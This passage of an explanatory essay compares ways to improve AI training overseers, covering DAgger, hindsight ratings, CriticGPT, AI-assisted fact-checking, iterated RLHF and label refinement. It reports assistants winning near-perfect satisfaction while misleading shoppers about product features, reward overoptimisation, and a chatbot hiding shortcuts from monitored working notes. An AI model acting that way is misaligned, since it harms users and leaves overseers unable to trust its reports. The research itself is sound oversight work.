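The companies involved also control much of the evidence. OpenAI investigated its own update, and outsiders can't check its explanation by retraining GPT-4o with the thumbs signal left out. OpenAI's user trial, an A/B test, compared two versions of ChatGPT, but neither company compared a system trained by copying with one trained on ratings. ChatGPT and Amazon's recruiting tool did different jobs for different people a decade apart, so how quickly each company found its problem is weak evidence about the two training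 methods.

For a fair comparison, developers would start with two copies of the same model. They would train one on additional demonstrations and the other on ratings, both from the same overseers, and assign users to the two systems at random. Outside experts would then audit random samples of both systems' answers, including those that nobody had complained about.

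## Studies that improve the overseer

If the hospital's chatbot gives too many wrong answers, the hospital can either pay the doctor to write better demonstrations or help her give better ratings. Researchers have tested both kinds of improvement, mostly in separate experiments. Some researchers measured only how much the overseer improved and never trained a system on the improved demonstrations or ratings.

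### Correcting a copy in its own situations

More demonstrations don't always repair a copy, because the doctor may never get into the situations where the copy goes wrong. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect her answers in those situations. At the hospital it would work like this:

1. The doctor conducts some consultations, and the developers train a first copy on them.
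2. The copy conducts new consultations.
3. At every point where the copy wrote a message, the doctor writes the message she would have sent.
4. The developers merge her messages with all the earlier data and train a new copy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep whichever copy does best in a separate test.

Early copies make many mistakes that later ones won't, so the doctor can take some of the turns in step 2. She acts with probability β at each turn, and β shrinks each round.

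Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. A person supplied the steering. A copy trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because they were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, ordinary copies often got stuck against obstacles. Their demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's copies also got stuck at first, but the program then supplied the right action for that position.

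For a task of T steps, the theory promises that after roughly T rounds at least one copy disagrees with the demonstrator, in the situations the copy itself reaches, at a rate of at most

ε_N + c/T

where c is a constant and ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on all the situations collected. If the network can't represent the doctor's behavior in those situations, ε_N stays high and further rounds don't help.

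Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to agents that repair software. The demonstrator was a 30-billion-parameter model, and the learners had 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of 466 real software problems that each learner solved.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying the demonstrator's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
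| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With DAgger, the smaller learner solved about 20 more problems than with ordinary copying, and the larger one solved about 30 more. In on-policy distillation, the learner works alone from the start, and many early attempts are hopeless. In DAgger, the demonstrator takes many of the early turns, so more attempts reach a point where its advice is useful. Reinforcement learning on test results hardly improved either learner, but it used only 293 training tasks, while the other methods had 2,338 available.

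Extra data kept improving DAgger after it had stopped improving ordinary copying. On a subset of 100 problems, ordinary copying peaked at 20 percent and then fell to 19 percent, while DAgger reached 26 percent. The demonstrator stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from asking it about different situations.

Whoever supplies the corrections must be able to do the task, because a doctor who believes in an outdated dose will add more examples of it in every round. Merging the data also preserves her past mistakes. If she learns the new dose after four of five equal rounds, four fifths of the relevant examples will still contain the old one. A copy that gives the most common answer will keep giving the old dose until someone corrects or deletes those examples.

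### Letting raters see the outcome

A rater who grades a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the system's claims can influence that guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore showed raters a simulated outcome before asking for their judgment.

They used a shopping task like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, in which only the assistant can see whether a product has the feature the user needs, such as 8K resolution in a television. A language model with 70 billion parameters played the user, simulated what happened after the decision and then compared two conversations. The developers trained the assistant on 10,000 such comparisons.

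The researchers measured how well each user fared by a score they call true utility:

- 0 if the user buys nothing
- −1 if the user buys a product without the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest product with the feature divided by the price the user paid

If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,000 and the user pays $1,250 for another one, the utility is 0.8. The table shows the results for the assistant based on Llama-2-7b. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

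| Training method | When raters judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of users bought a product without the feature they needed, even though their satisfaction was almost perfect. They would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight ratings, users did slightly better than if they had bought nothing.

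Hindsight helps because the simulator doesn't rely on what the assistant told the user. The assistant can still influence the user's decision, but it can't make a missing feature appear in the outcome. The simulator doesn't have to be very good. Reinforcement learning still achieved a utility of 0.12 when the assistant's own small model replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator. But if a medical simulator had learned the doctor's outdated guideline, it might show patients recovering on the wrong dose, and her ratings would then be no better than before.

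How far ahead raters need to see depends on how much later outcomes matter. Suppose raters see N steps beyond the conversation, each step's reward lies within a range of width R, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before it. What they don't see can change the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

R · γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and one step per week, showing raters 20 weeks reduces this limit from 9 to about 1.1. With γ = 0.99, later weeks count almost as much as earlier ones, and the same 20 weeks reduce the limit only from 99 to 81. Raters would need to see a much longer simulation for a drug whose side effects build up over years than for a television.

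Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two assistants, both based on Llama-3-8b and trained by direct preference optimization.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Users' immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Users' rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

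A company that collected only immediate ratings would have found the two assistants equally good. The study gives strong evidence that the repaired assistant served people better, but simulated raters supplied all its training data, so the study didn't test whether people's own hindsight ratings would train an assistant as well. People who bought nothing also received no further information, so they couldn't mark an assistant down for wrongly talking them out of a good purchase.

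### AI assistance for raters

Another way to improve ratings is to have an AI system point out possible errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model, CriticGPT, to do this for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs and described each one. They then rated the model's critiques of these programs, and reinforcement learning made highly rated critiques more common.

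CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with natural errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The model also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

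The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such low ratings only 6 percent of the time. This difference doesn't only reflect how much the critiques helped raters, because CriticGPT also selected which answers received this review.

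McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews produced a better ChatGPT because they considered the experiment too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the trained system, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases. Suppose the doctor misses a random 10 percent of errors on her own and 5 percent with a critic's help. If the critic's reviews never cover kidney function, the remaining 5 percent may nearly all involve kidney patients. A reward model largely averages out random misses, but it can learn from these consistent ones to reward answers that ignore kidney disease. Training could then make the chatbot worse for those patients even though the doctor's ratings were more accurate overall.

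In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied fact-checking on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and individual people were right 75.1 percent of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for a majority vote of people. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

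The researchers then gave people nine kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Only showing them search results and quoted evidence without the AI's verdict clearly raised accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent for individuals. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the verdict was right but worse than unaided people if it was wrong.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with votes from people who saw the evidence raised overall accuracy from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. Some of that gain may come from practice rather than the evidence, because the lower figure came from an earlier round and raters had gained experience since then. The initial test result (p = 0.023) is also weaker than it looks, because with nine kinds of help, the chance of at least one such result by luck could be as high as one in five.

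In a later round, unaided individuals reached 82.7 percent accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1. The evidence display no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced accuracy. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting the help they give raters as the raters improve. They measured only the accuracy of the ratings and did not train Gemini on them, so the study does not show how much a system would gain from training on ratings that are 2 points more accurate.

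### Why ratings need repeated repair

Fixing one error in the doctor's ratings gives an approval-seeking system an incentive to produce her other errors more often. In the worked example, 5 percent of her answers are wrong but convincing. Suppose 4 of those percentage points come from an outdated dose and 1 from a missed drug interaction. The hospital teaches her the new dose, and she corrects both her demonstrations for the copy and her ratings for best-of-64.

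| Error | Copy: before | Copy: after | Best-of-64: before | Best-of-64: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated dose | 4% | 0 | 77% | almost 0 |
| Missed interaction | 1% | 1% | 19% | 47% |
| Plain errors | 25% | 25% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Total | 30% | 26% | 96% | 47% |

The same lesson removes 49 points of error from the approval-seeking system and only 4 from the copy, because selection had multiplied the dose error in the approval-seeking system. But the lesson also more than doubles that system's missed interactions, because selection had favored the dose error whenever both appeared among the draws. The hospital now has to discover the missed interactions and teach her about them too. In the copy, missed interactions stay at 1 percent, provided that retraining doesn't disturb its other answers.

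Developers can make repairs repeatedly during training by collecting new ratings of the system's latest outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter model, standing in for the human overseer, chose the better one. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices and optimized a policy against it.

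The gap between the reward model's scores and the overseer's narrowed with each round. After the first round, the overseer's average score fell below zero when the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the overseer's average score stayed positive at the same divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every method.

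Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. The most reliable way to train each round's policy was to start again from the original imitation-trained policy and optimize it against the new reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, so training on a better reward model did not reliably undo the effects of training on a worse one. They attribute the failure to recover partly to the policy's answers becoming less varied, which left later training little to choose from.

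The simulated overseer was right by definition, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so retraining could fix only the reward model's mistakes in predicting the overseer's judgments.

A repair can also hide the errors it was meant to remove. Suppose the hospital reads the text its chatbot writes while working on a problem, and penalizes the chatbot when that text shows a shortcut, such as giving a dose from memory instead of looking it up. The chatbot can then avoid the penalty either by looking up the dose or by leaving the shortcut out of the text.

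The number of openly discussed shortcuts would fall by the same amount in both cases. The hospital would do better to correct the chatbot's answers but not its working notes, so that an auditor can still use the notes to find the next error.

### Using the same comparisons in two ways

None of these studies improved one overseer and then retrained the same system twice, once on the new demonstrations and once on the new ratings. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) came close in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They used the same kind of feedback, comparisons between two answers, either to optimize a model directly or to repair the demonstrations it learned from.

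They had a small language model write flawed demonstrations in mathematics, database programming and safe instruction-following. A larger model learned to imitate these. Another small model then compared answers, also with mistakes. For direct optimization, the researchers used direct preference optimization. Their alternative, iterative label refinement, works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate copy on each.
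2. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the evaluator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the evaluator prefers the new answer, up to 15 percent of the whole set per round.
5. Train a new copy from scratch on the revised set.

The split into halves matters because a copy tends to repeat the mistakes in demonstrations it has seen, but often does better than its demonstrator on new questions. Replacing demonstrations without asking the evaluator made the system worse.

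When both the demonstrations and the comparisons were flawed, direct optimization brought little or no improvement, while label refinement, which repairs the demonstrations, helped on all three kinds of task. Ye and colleagues attribute direct optimization's poor results to the KL penalty. A weak penalty let the model exploit the evaluator's mistakes, and a strong one kept the model too close to a copy that had already learned the demonstrator's mistakes. Label refinement avoids this conflict because it trains each new copy from scratch.

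The researchers also tested an evaluator that always picked the better answer. With this evaluator, direct optimization worked, but repairing the demonstrations produced a larger improvement from the same number of comparisons. This is the most direct evidence on which approach benefits faster from better judgment, and it favors imitation when the original demonstrations are poor. When the demonstrations were already correct, repairing them was unnecessary and direct optimization helped.

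A test with people gave a similar result. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker was asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, and mistakenly described an unmapped wood. Another worker later replaced that answer with a model's correct explanation. After two rounds, refinement had improved the model more than direct optimization had.

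Label refinement still depends on the evaluator's judgment. Because of the 15 percent limit, the share of wrong demonstrations can't rise by more than 15 percentage points in a round, whatever the evaluator gets wrong. But if the doctor prefers a convincing error to the right answer, the error will survive every comparison between the two, and new errors of this kind can enter the set in each round. Ye and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which might use better comparisons more effectively.

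The faster route may also depend on which behavior needs repair. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its original training and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning demonstrations are therefore a natural place to look for a safety flaw in Gemini, though the researchers caution that the finding may not hold for other models or later versions.
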